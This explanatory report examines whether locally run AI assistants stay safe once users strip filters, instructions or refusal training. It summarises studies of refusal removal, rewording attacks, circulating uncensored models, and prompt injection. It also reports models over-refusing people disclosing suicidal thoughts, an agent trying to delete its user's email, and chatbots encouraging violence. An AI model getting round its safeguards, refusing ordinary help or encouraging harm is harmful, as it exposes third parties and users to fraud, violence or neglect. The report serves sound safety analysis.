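# Whether a locally run AI assistant can stay safe when users remove its constraints, and who bears the risk of misuse

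## How an AI assistant runs on a personal computer, and who is involved

A locally run AI assistant is one whose model, or at least controlling software, runs on hardware the user controls. Most people are more familiar with assistants they reach through a website or app, which run in a company's data centre and for which the company decides what the assistant will and won't do. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, points out that regulation and safety techniques have mostly been built on the assumption that AI runs in data centres. People run models at home or in the office for ordinary reasons. A law firm can keep privileged documents off other companies' servers, a hospital can anonymise radiology reports without sending them out, and no provider can raise the price or discontinue the model. But the same control lets users switch off or remove the limits the assistant came with,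 which raises the questions of whether such an assistant can be safe in any useful sense and who bears the risk when somebody misuses it.

Some of those limits are built-in constraints, which training puts into the model, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Others are external constraints, which sit outside the model, such as standing instructions, filters, permission prompts, monitoring and account bans.

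### Weights, compression and the program that runs them

A language model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called weights. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, describes them as the billions of values, learned during training, that effectively make up the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. This is less than the standard definition of open source requires, which includes the data recipe. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included it. The missing recipe matters little for safety, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and change how it behaves.

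Memory is the main obstacle to running a large model on a personal computer. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with 30 billion weights needs about 60 billion bytes. Quantization reduces this by rounding each weight to one of a smaller set of values. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, so the software also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights to limit the rounding error. At 4 bits, the 30 billion weights take up roughly 15 billion bytes. Meta's Muse Glimmer, a model of that size released in August 2026 for local agents, needs more than 55 GB in full and less than 20 GB in Meta's own compressed versions, according to *Open-weight AI models*. Sokhansanj notes that precision can go as low as 3 bits, with some loss of quality but results that are still adequate for typical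 use.

Speed depends on memory too. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), the computer has to read through the model's weights again. For a single user, this reading limits speed more than the calculation does, as Raffel (2025) explains in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*. A machine that reads 300 GB a second can read a 15 GB model at most 20 times a second, so it can produce at most 20 tokens a second. A mixture-of-experts model is faster for its size because it uses only some of its weights for each token. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 35 billion weights and uses about 3 billion for each token. Raffel gives it as an example of a model that runs at useful speed on a current laptop.

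An inference engine is the program that runs the model. Clyburn's *The state of open source AI models in 2025* (2026) describes the usual routine as downloading a model from a public registry such as Hugging Face and running it in an engine such as Ollama. The engine loads the weights and splits the user's text into tokens. It then calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends, without checking what the text is about.

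### What an agent framework adds

An inference engine only produces text, and an agent framework turns that text into actions. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that came out in November 2025 and spread quickly, runs on the user's computer and can act without a prompt. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026), it is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life, including their inbox, calendar, programs, browser and chat apps. A personal agent is an assistant that uses tools like these to act on one person's behalf, often unattended.

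*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the framework into five parts. A gateway connects to messaging services and routes incoming messages. A runtime assembles the text that goes to the model, including earlier conversation and the available tools, and processes the model's output. When the model calls a tool, the tool layer carries out the action, such as opening a file or sending a message, and returns the result to the model for the next step. Skills are add-on packages, some written by strangers, that give the agent new abilities. Stored sessions carry information from one conversation into later ones. If a chatbot misreads a web page, it gives a bad answer, but an agent can also send an email based on the mistake and may still have the mistake in its stored history a week later.

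All this makes prompts long, and long prompts need memory. Ollama recommends room for at least 64,000 tokens when its engine serves OpenClaw. OpenClaw's *Local models* recommends two fully equipped Mac Studio computers or the equivalent, at $30,000 or more, and treats a single 24 GB graphics card as fit only for lighter work. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* pairs a card of that size with a 27-billion-weight model, and cards of 12 to 16 GB with models of 9 to 12 billion weights. The $30,000 setup is for an agent that runs comfortably, whereas NVIDIA, which sells graphics cards, lists what is enough for a working one. OpenClaw also warns that small or heavily compressed models are more open to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read.

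### One request, hosted and local

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a message that looks like a bank's security notice and send it to two hundred addresses.

On a hosted service, the user first signs in, so the company can link the request to an account. The company's software places its standing instructions before the user's words, and the user can't delete them. An input filter, often a smaller model trained to spot dangerous requests, checks the text and may block it. If the request gets through, the main model may refuse because of its training. If the model writes the message anyway, an output filter can catch it. The company also monitors usage, and an analyst who notices one account asking for bank notices all week can ban the account.

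These layers change what a customer can get out of a model. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart ran a joint test of hacking ability. They tested the closed American models with such safeguards switched off, to reduce refusals and measure the most the models could do. CAISI (2026) notes that the public versions have the safeguards on.

A company that hosts its model can also respond after a problem appears. It can patch a filter or retrain the model, and every customer gets the change at once. On 8 December 2026, Martin reports, Anthropic said that it would block all customers from using its Claude models for work on breaking encryption. A hosting company can also withdraw a model or close it to some people. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Mythos model, an order a company can follow only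 if it controls access.

Now the same request goes to an open-weight model on the user's own machine, where the user can rewrite the standing instructions. The agent framework passes the text straight to the model, and the only safeguard at that point is any tendency to refuse that the developer trained into the weights. If the model complies, the agent sends the emails. The user's mail provider may still detect two hundred identical bank notices, as it might if the user had typed them by hand.

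| Protection | On a local set-up | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Present if the user writes or keeps them | The developer can suggest them but not impose them |
| Input and output filters | Absent unless the user installs them | Nobody can impose them on every copy |
| Trained refusals | Present in the weights as the developer released them | Users can weaken them; the developer cannot restore them in an altered copy |
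| Usage monitoring | Absent; any log stays with the user | Lost to the developer |
| Account bans | Absent; running the model takes no account | Lost to the developer |
| Later patches | Optional; the user must fetch a new version | The developer can publish a fix but not replace old copies |
| Withdrawal of the model | Absent | Lost; copies stay in circulation |

A careful user can restore some of these safeguards by adding a filter, a log and a rule that the agent must ask before it sends anything, but nobody can make a hostile user do so. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that took part in the joint test, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that monitoring, filters and bans require control over access, so a developer that publishes weights permanently gives up the power to apply them universally. Refusal training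 remains in the downloaded model, but AISI says it is often easy to reverse. A modified model, one whose built-in constraints someone has deliberately weakened or removed, may comply with many requests that the original refused.

### Three arrangements with one name

People use "local AI" for set-ups with quite different protections. In a fully local set-up, the model and the agent framework both run on the user's hardware, and everything in the table applies. The user's text stays on that hardware unless a tool sends it elsewhere.

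A user can just as easily run the agent framework at home and have it call a hosted model over the internet. OpenClaw's *Ollama* lists settings for local models only, hosted models only, or both together. When the model is hosted, the provider can still filter and monitor whatever passes through it and ban users, and the user's emails and files go to the provider with the request. But the provider doesn't control which folders on the home machine the agent may open, whether it asks before sending, or which skills the user has added. A user with both kinds of model connected can also give the local model a request that the hosted one declined.

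A home machine can also serve a model to others. One set-up in OpenClaw's *Common recipes* puts the model on a separate machine on the local network. An owner who opens that machine to housemates, friends or the internet is running a small hosted service. The owner could in principle filter and log requests and ban users, but has no staff to do it. Some owners open their machines by accident, and Krebs on Security reported that many users had left their OpenClaw control pages open to the internet.

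### The parties

The developer trains the model and releases it, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. A modifier alters a released model and passes it on. Many modifiers have innocent aims. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, originally needed several data-centre servers, and an outside company compressed it so that high-end consumer machines could run it. Other modifiers remove the built-in constraints. A distributor hosts or repackages models for download, as Hugging Face does. Software makers supply the inference engine and the agent framework that run the assistant. One organisation can hold several of these roles. Meta compressed its own model, and Ollama offers hosted models as well as an engine for local ones.

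The deployer puts the system into use, and the user gives it instructions. In a business these are usually different people. When a bank puts a chatbot on its website, the bank is the deployer, its customers are the users, and the bank can set limits that the customers can't lift. At home, one person picks the model, writes the standing instructions, connects the mail account, decides which actions need approval, and types the requests. European Union law uses "deployer" more narrowly, but in the everyday sense the user of a personal deployment is nearly always its deployer too, so there is no separate deployer to check the user's conduct. When a home machine serves other people, however, its owner deploys a system that others use.

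A third party is someone who is affected by the assistant but neither runs nor supplies it, such as the two hundred people who receive the false bank notice. They have not agreed to anything, and they may never learn which model wrote the notice.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How much the missing protections matter depends on what the models can do. AISI measured this for hacking in July 2026. It gave open-weight and closed models the same tests, found the closed model that each open one matched, and counted the months between their release dates. One set of tests consisted of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. The other set used simulated company networks. On the one that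 AISI describes in detail, a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gives the network result less weight because it rests on fewer scenarios, and it warns against applying either result to skills other than hacking.

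AISI published a newer measurement on 8 December, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It reports that Kimi, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, does about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four or five months after Mythos 5, and AISI concludes that this gap "has broadly held". The samples are small. On the easiest network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin, a difference that chance could easily produce. Neither broke into the hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models have done, and none of the networks had human defenders. Kimi refused none of the tasks, even though AISI had not modified it.

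Other measures give similar figures. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated that in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity. They caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The gap looks shorter on general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best open-weight model was at the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

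These figures describe the largest open-weight models, which few home computers could run. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which take up some 550 GB even at 4 bits each. For models that fit on one top-end gaming card, the research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the lag was 6 to 12 months, and perhaps longer in real use, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to the benchmarks. That estimate is old for this field, but Raffel's laptop example is consistent with it. On one general index, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B scores about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a hosted model from autumn 2025. If the lag has stayed in that range, by the end of 2027 single home computers could run models with many of the capabilities that hosted providers now guard, without those providers' filters or monitoring.

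## What it means for a locally run assistant to be safe

Whether an assistant is safe depends on the system, the kind of harm, the people exposed to it and the conditions of use. The same model can run offline on one laptop and with access to an email account on another, and only the second set-up can send a stranger a false invoice. Engineers already assess self-driving cars this way, for particular roads, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. Work on large language models is more often "upstream", which means it examines what a model might do in any setting, such as explain how to make a bomb.

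The International AI Safety Report, a survey commissioned by the British government, defines safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises that definition for focusing mainly on the model's outputs, when harm depends on everything around the model. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a safety claim also has to cover every state of the system and its surroundings that the designers foresee. That standard is hard for a locally run assistant to meet, because its owner can swap the model, delete the standing instructions or connect a bank account. An assistant may be safe as supplied but unsafe after its owner changes it, and people who argue about local AI often have different versions in mind.

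People who call an assistant safe may have different harms in mind. They may mean that it will not help a user who intends harm (misuse resistance), that it will not cause harm its user did not intend (accident safety), or that it will not harm the user (user protection). These overlap, since an agent that deletes its owner's photographs by mistake fails on both accident safety and user protection. But user protection can also fail when the assistant does what the user wants, for example by praising a plan to stop taking medication.

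*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) defines security problems as those that involve a malicious person, and safety problems as the rest. By that definition, misuse and prompt injection are both security problems. This report instead treats prompt injection as a failure of accident safety, because the malicious person is an outsider and the user never wanted the result.

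### The argument that it cannot stay safe

The argument against locally run assistants has two premises:

1. A safe assistant resists harmful use, even by its owner.
2. Whoever controls the weights and the software can remove that resistance.

If both are true, an assistant under its owner's full control stays safe only while the owner chooses to leave it alone.

This conclusion concerns only resistance to misuse. Someone planning a fraud has a reason to remove a model's refusals, but hardly anyone wants an agent that loses files. Owners do weaken their own protection against accidents out of impatience, for instance by switching off tiresome permission prompts, but better design can reduce this. The conclusion is also about what owners can do. Many will never remove the refusals, and how easily they could is a question for experiments. People who build and study these models disagree about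 whether safety requires resistance to the owner at all, which is partly a question of definition.

### The tool view

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote a program that removes refusals from open-weight models. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, he compares AI to a search engine and calls criminal use "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". On this view, a safe assistant is like a safe table saw, which should stop before it cuts off a finger but isn't expected to check what the wood is for. Preventing accidents and protecting users still matter, and a home assistant could do both.

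But people do build resistance into some tools. Many colour photocopiers will not copy banknotes, and they are still tools. Whether a tool should resist its owner seems to depend on how badly it could hurt other people, and on whether it can recognise the harmful job without spoiling the ordinary ones. The search engine is also a poor comparison for an agent. A search engine finds pages about breaking into networks, whereas the open-weight models in AISI's tests carried out parts of a simulated break-in themselves. (Whether the tool view excuses the toolmaker is a separate question.)

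The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise the stronger objection that a model often can't recognise a harmful job. Their example in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) is a phishing email, which may say that a deadline is near and ask the reader to click on a link. Only the page behind the link is malicious, and the model never sees it, so a model that refused to write any phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all. They find the same problem in biology, where most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology. They conclude that the main defences belong where the attack arrives, in mail scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

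They allow exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to make it. They originally put sexual images made without the subject's consent in the same group, but removed them after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about who has consented. A developer can still block all nude images, as many do, because this restricts users much less than blocking all email would. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, generalises from cases like these, arguing that some protections work best in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help.

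Narayanan and Kapoor have since kept to the main argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call the limitation inherent, because the harmful plan exists only in the attacker's own software, which combines individually harmless steps. They grant that training a model to refuse makes misuse somewhat harder for casual wrongdoers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to stay widely available, and describe such training as one part of a broad set of defences.

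Personal agents weaken this argument somewhat. An agent that writes a false bank notice, builds the login page behind it and sends the message has handled the whole fraud, so it has the context that a model would otherwise lack. Narayanan and Kapoor considered giving models more context about their users but advised against it, because a program with wide access to personal data is a security risk. Many owners of personal agents have given them that access anyway. Fraudsters can still hide the overall plan from the model if they are careful, though some may not be.

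So the first premise holds for some harms but sets an impossible standard for others. NPR's report mentions someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. A model can refuse a request like that because the request reveals its purpose. No assistant, whether it runs at home or in a data centre, can meet the standard when the harm lies entirely in what the user does later.

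Even where models can refuse, they do so inconsistently. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a benchmark pilot in which almost a third of AI models' answers gave meaningful help with preparing terrorism, even with guardrails in place. The guardrails that a local model's owner can remove are therefore only a partial protection, and some models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's hacking tests, show little protection to begin with.

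### The case for user control

These constraints, whether partial or not, have drawbacks for honest users. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied discussions from 2023 to January 2025 on a large forum for people who run models on their own machines. The reasons members gave, together with arguments from researchers and policy writers, make a serious case for letting users decide.

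Privacy is the most practical reason to run an assistant locally. One forum member used a language model in therapy and needed to keep patients' information on local hardware. *Can AI interview?* (2026) describes an automated interviewer that can run on local models, partly because people tell interviewers personal things in confidence. A hosting company may intend to keep such material private and still be legally required to hand it over. Rescorla notes that a court ordered OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs in its litigation with the *New York Times*.

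All of this supports running a model locally and objecting to any scheme that would monitor people's home computers, but not removing refusals, since a model that refuses to help build a bomb keeps a patient's notes just as private. A modified model may even be worse for privacy. Rescorla warns that a local model can behave maliciously if an untrustworthy party trained it, and people often know little about whoever altered the copy they downloaded.

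Over-refusal bothers people more directly. Forum members called the filters on commercial models "paternalistic", and one compared a limited model to "a dull knife that can't cut". The harm can be much worse than annoyance. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, refused, deflected or gave a generic reply to between 21% and 28% of them, depending on the collection of posts, even though these people had not asked for dangerous information. Most of the other models rarely did this, so over-refusal looks more like a fault of particular models, which a user can avoid by choosing a better one, than an inevitable result of constraining a model.

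Security researchers have a professional reason to want an unrestricted model. Somebody has to find a flaw in a program before anyone can fix it, and a request to find flaws looks the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if models refuse such work, defenders lose the help while determined attackers train their own models. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, says police may also want an unrestricted model to simulate terrorist attacks.

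One answer is to lift the limits only for vetted users. This is feasible, since the American and British institutes used closed models with their safeguards off in their July tests. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel suggest in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers might one day release some weights only to verified users. This works well for a government laboratory, but less well for a volunteer who maintains a free program and has no standing with any AI company.

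Writers also want the freedom to create convincing murderers and bigots, whom an overly cautious model writes badly. Lee and colleagues found people using unrestricted models for horror stories and for erotic role-play, which users defended as safer than conventional pornography. The usual objection is that a model can't distinguish a novelist from someone pretending to be one. Rescorla cites a case in which researchers obtained a phishing email by presenting it as part of a novel. Fiction is still a good reason to loosen a model's limits, but a weak reason to remove them all, because few novels need instructions that work. A model could write a poisoner's thoughts in full and leave the dose vague.

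The deepest argument is political. Weidmann objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and warns that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structure forever". AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) likewise speaks of "digital feudalism", and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases and heavy-handed guardrails could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. Rescorla mentions two real cases, Chinese models that refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and a period when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Musk effusively. The June order that barred foreign nationals from Mythos showed how quickly a government can close a hosted model to most of the world.

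Open release still leaves a few companies to decide which models are fit to publish, though. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that each developer makes this judgment alone, with no shared standard. The people a misused model would hurt have no say. These critics still value open weights, which let schools, start-ups and independent researchers use and examine systems that would otherwise be closed to them. The worry about concentrated power is a strong reason to keep capable models in many hands and to let people remove political censorship from them, but a much weaker reason to accept a model that helps someone plan a bombing.

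Together, these arguments justify running an assistant locally and giving users considerable freedom to adjust its limits. They show that misuse resistance has drawbacks, but not that it is irrelevant to safety.

### Four deployments

A novelist might run a modified model offline, with no tools connected, to write a thriller. The model no longer resists misuse and would help a poisoner as readily as a writer. But the novelist intends no harm and nobody else uses the machine, so the loss endangers no one. The other two claims are hardly tested here, because the model can't act on anything and the novelist wants only a story. This deployment is safe, although the same model on a shared family computer might not be.

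An agent with email access can do damage even when its model is unmodified and its owner is honest. Rescorla mentions one that tried to delete all the messages of its user, a Meta employee who works on AI safety. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests would not have helped, because deleting email is an ordinary request. This was a failure of accident safety, and also of user protection, because the messages belonged to the user. If an agent sends a confidential message to the wrong address, the harm falls on the person whose secret it was. The owner's control is less of a problem in accidents than in misuse, because the owner wants the protection to work and has good reason to limit what the agent may do.

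A would-be fraudster wants the opposite. NPR's report describes a user of a cybercrime forum who asked how to get round a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another who recommended a program for removing them. Once the guardrails are gone, the assistant no longer resists misuse. The other two claims may still hold, which makes matters worse for everyone else, because a fraudster would choose an assistant that never makes mistakes and never troubles its owner.

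The hardest case is an isolated user whom a compliant model encourages towards violence. In April NCITE (2026) let members of Congress ask modified models about attacks and explosives, and the models answered in detail. Some of these models cheerfully call a plan to build a bomb a great idea. Hunter told NPR that the encouragement worried him more than the information, and said to "imagine somebody that has no other kind of social connection."

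User protection fails first in this case. If the person starts to plan an attack and the model helps, misuse resistance also fails, and other people are in danger. The conversation helps to create the harmful purpose here, whereas in the usual picture of misuse the user already has one at the start. *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), from ISD, a research institute that studies extremism, describes how this could happen: many chatbots flatter their users and imitate human connection, which can make people trust them and depend on them emotionally.

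Ordinary chatbots with their constraints in place can also respond harmfully. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that when users expressed violent thoughts in real conversations, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases. Those users were in unusual difficulty, so the figure is a poor guide to typical conversations. The choice of chatbot also makes a large difference. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes a study in which one chatbot gave 162 higher-risk answers out of 180, compared with roughly one in 30 for mainstream systems.

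Mainstream models have particular trouble with people in crisis. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), every model tested gave more harmful or inappropriate replies to messages about self-harm than to messages about any other kind of crisis. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that models responded less safely to distress when it came with delusions, even though those messages contained at least as many warning words.

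Little is known about whether removing the constraints makes this worse. There appears to be no published study of how vulnerable people fare with modified models. Research on these models has concentrated on deliberate wrongdoing. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), for example, tested 20 of them with requests about topics such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulation.

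The nearest evidence comes from Goel and colleagues, who suppressed refusals in two small open-weight models and had them answer the posts about suicide again. An AI judge checked each reply for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress, giving false information or agreeing uncritically. On posts from Reddit, the share of replies with at least one fault rose from 45% to 71% in one model and from 48% to 72% in the other. Both models also became less likely to mention the risk of suicide. The sample deliberately included many posts that the models had originally refused, and the researchers tested single replies, whereas Hunter is concerned about a relationship that builds over weeks. The result still counts against the idea that removing refusals simply makes a model more helpful.

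Removing refusals doesn't necessarily make a model more flattering. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) found that making models more flattering barely changed how often they refused harmful requests, which suggests that the two traits are largely separate. The experiment didn't test whether changing refusals affects flattery, so it can't rule that out. But the cheerfulness that Hunter noticed may well have been in the original models, which didn't show it in response to plans for bombs because they refused those requests.

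Without altering the two models, Goel and colleagues also gave them instructions that clinicians had helped write on how to acknowledge distress, check whether the person is safe and point them towards help. Faulty replies to the same Reddit posts fell to about 3%, and refusals almost disappeared. A home user could paste similar instructions into a local assistant in a minute. But the isolated person in Hunter's example would have to know that such instructions exist, want to use them, and leave them in place when distressed.

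## What protection is left after users remove the constraints

Users can remove a local assistant's constraints by running the model without filters or monitoring, rewriting its standing instructions, or altering its weights. The first two methods leave the model as its developer released it, and users can reverse them in minutes. Altering the weights changes how the model itself responds, and copies of the altered model can reach people who would never have altered one themselves.

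### Running the model without filters or monitoring

A local model starts out without a hosted service's filters and monitoring, but Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have each published companion models that screen for harmful content. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) says that filters like these can be very valuable, but that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them.

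Without a filter, there is no second chance to catch the model's mistakes. Suppose a model answers 10 of every 100 harmful requests, and a filter would block nine of those answers. Removing the filter raises the number that get through from one to ten. Real filters may help less, because wording that gets past the model can also get past the filter. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers now layer several imperfect safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Monitoring catches patterns across many requests, such as the two hundred false bank notices, but only if the requests are logged.

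The model's trained refusals and outside defences such as spam filters remain. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives a rough comparison of hosted and open models. On two sets of harmful requests, commercial hosted models gave unsafe answers between 2.5% and 5.5% of the time, and open models generally did worse. Some of that gap may come from better training rather than filters.

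The user can add a filter or a log at any time, but the log will only cover what the assistant does after that.

### Rewriting the standing instructions

What a user loses by rewriting the standing instructions depends on what they contained. They might have given the assistant a role, a list of forbidden topics, a rule to ask before sending email, or guidance like the clinicians' advice in Goel and colleagues' experiment. A rule to ask first is only text that the model usually follows, and rewriting the instructions removes it. A permission prompt in the software remains after the rewrite and still holds up the action until someone answers it.

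The trained refusals remain here too, but they are less reliable than they seem, because the text around a request affects whether a model refuses it. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) found that changing this text generally raised compliance in open models with unmodified weights. Rewording the request alone can also raise compliance. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, a very small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, complied with 13.1% of harmful requests in their original wording and 91.5% when they were reworded in the most effective of 20 styles.

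Hosted models have this weakness as well, but at home a user can try as many wordings as they like and nobody will know.

The user undoes the change by putting the old instructions back. A personal agent may need a little more work, because its stored sessions still contain answers it gave under the replacement instructions.

### Altering the weights

Altering the weights can be cheap. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that stripped most of the safety training from a 70-billion-weight model for less than $200 with 2024 technology. Most people who want such a model don't need to spend even that, because they can download one already altered. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original repositories of such models and 8,164 redistributions.

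Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that after a single alteration, copies of a model with compromised safeguards can reach many users. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2. They add that the largest models are harder to misuse like this because running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise. These requirements are less of an obstacle with smaller models that fit on a home computer.

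Honest users can weaken a model's refusals by accident. Many organisations fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples to improve it for their work. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested 15 fine-tuned versions of each of eight open models. In 74 of the 120 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least five percentage points. A small firm that fine-tunes a model to process its invoices could lose some of the protection without noticing, because the model would still process them correctly.

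A model that loses its refusals, whether deliberately or by accident, usually keeps its knowledge, because safety training mostly teaches it how to respond to certain requests without erasing what it has learned. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), for example, models refused to give the answers to certain geography questions but could still recognise the right answer in a list. Similarly, in the fine-tuning study, a simple test of a model's internal activity could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after the model's refusals had weakened.

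An owner can undo the change by going back to the original weights, and may be able to restore some refusals by further training, but neither step affects anyone else's copy.

### How often altered models comply

Sokhansanj made the first large study of altered models in circulation. A keyword search of Hugging Face, up to September 2025, found 8,608 repositories that appeared to hold models with weakened constraints. Sokhansanj chose 20 of these models, with roughly 14 to 70 billion weights each, to cover the main families, and added five unaltered models for comparison. Sokhansanj gave all 25 the same 50 requests, such as one for a phishing script aimed at elderly people. Apart from three simple attempts to talk the model out of its rules, the requests used no tricks.

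OpenAI's GPT-5 then classified each answer as full, partial or no compliance. Sokhansanj checked these classifications by grading 300 answers by hand. In 99.7% of those cases, the two grades agreed on whether the model had complied.

The unaltered models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the altered models with 80.0%. For one group of requests for harmful instructions, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. It rose least for requests for biased or stereotyped material. Size made no consistent difference, and some altered models with 14 billion weights complied at least as often as models with 70 billion. Someone with an ordinary gaming computer can therefore run a model that complies as often as a much larger one, though it is probably less competent.

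The two averages come from different sets of models, so they are not a strict before-and-after comparison. Only three of the five unaltered models had an altered version among the 20. One of the five was unusually compliant, at 39%, while the other four averaged about 14%. Neither point comes close to explaining the gap of 60 percentage points.

A bigger problem is that some responses the test counts as unsafe are ones many people would want from an assistant. Sokhansanj based many of the requests on European and Chinese regulations, so a model scored as unsafe if it wrote a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty or suggested how to organise an unsanctioned strike in Shenzhen. The 80% figure therefore shows how far alteration removes refusals in general, not the share of dangerous requests that these models fulfil.

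A model can also comply with a request but give a wrong answer, for example by listing incorrect steps for making a drug. The altered models stayed coherent, with nonsense in only 2.6% of answers and errors in 0.6%, but Sokhansanj did not test whether their instructions would work. Even a correct answer may add little to what a search engine would find, and it does no harm until someone acts on it.

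Newer measurements show that unaltered models vary widely in how often they comply with harmful requests. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) put 300 such requests to several models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.67% of them, Google's Gemma 2 9B with 12%, and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, with 91%. For those requests, a user would gain almost nothing by altering Mistral 7B.

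The choice of questions matters just as much. Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly everything in that test, but it complied with 33.8% of the harmful requests in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, the highest rate of the four models there. A compliance rate therefore means little outside its own test. Sokhansanj's result holds up because both groups faced the same questions and the gap between them was large, but the exact percentages would change with different questions.

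### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If users can remove refusals this easily, developers need durable safeguards, which are protections designed to keep working after the user has full control of the weights. The most promising so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. A model altered to stop refusing may then still lack the information needed to help with a weapon.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from unfiltered text and others from text without most of the material related to biological threats. Software flagged documents that contained too many terms from a blocklist, which were less than 10% of the total. The stricter filter discarded every flagged document. The milder one used a small classifier during the last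 phase of training to recheck the flagged documents and restore those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers then tested the models on biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. On the original multiple-choice test, picking the longest option was right 46% of the time, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a version in which the models never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge.

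The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. They trained them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The models remained substantially resistant to learning it, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, so this protection should survive the kind of harmless adaptation that weakens refusals.

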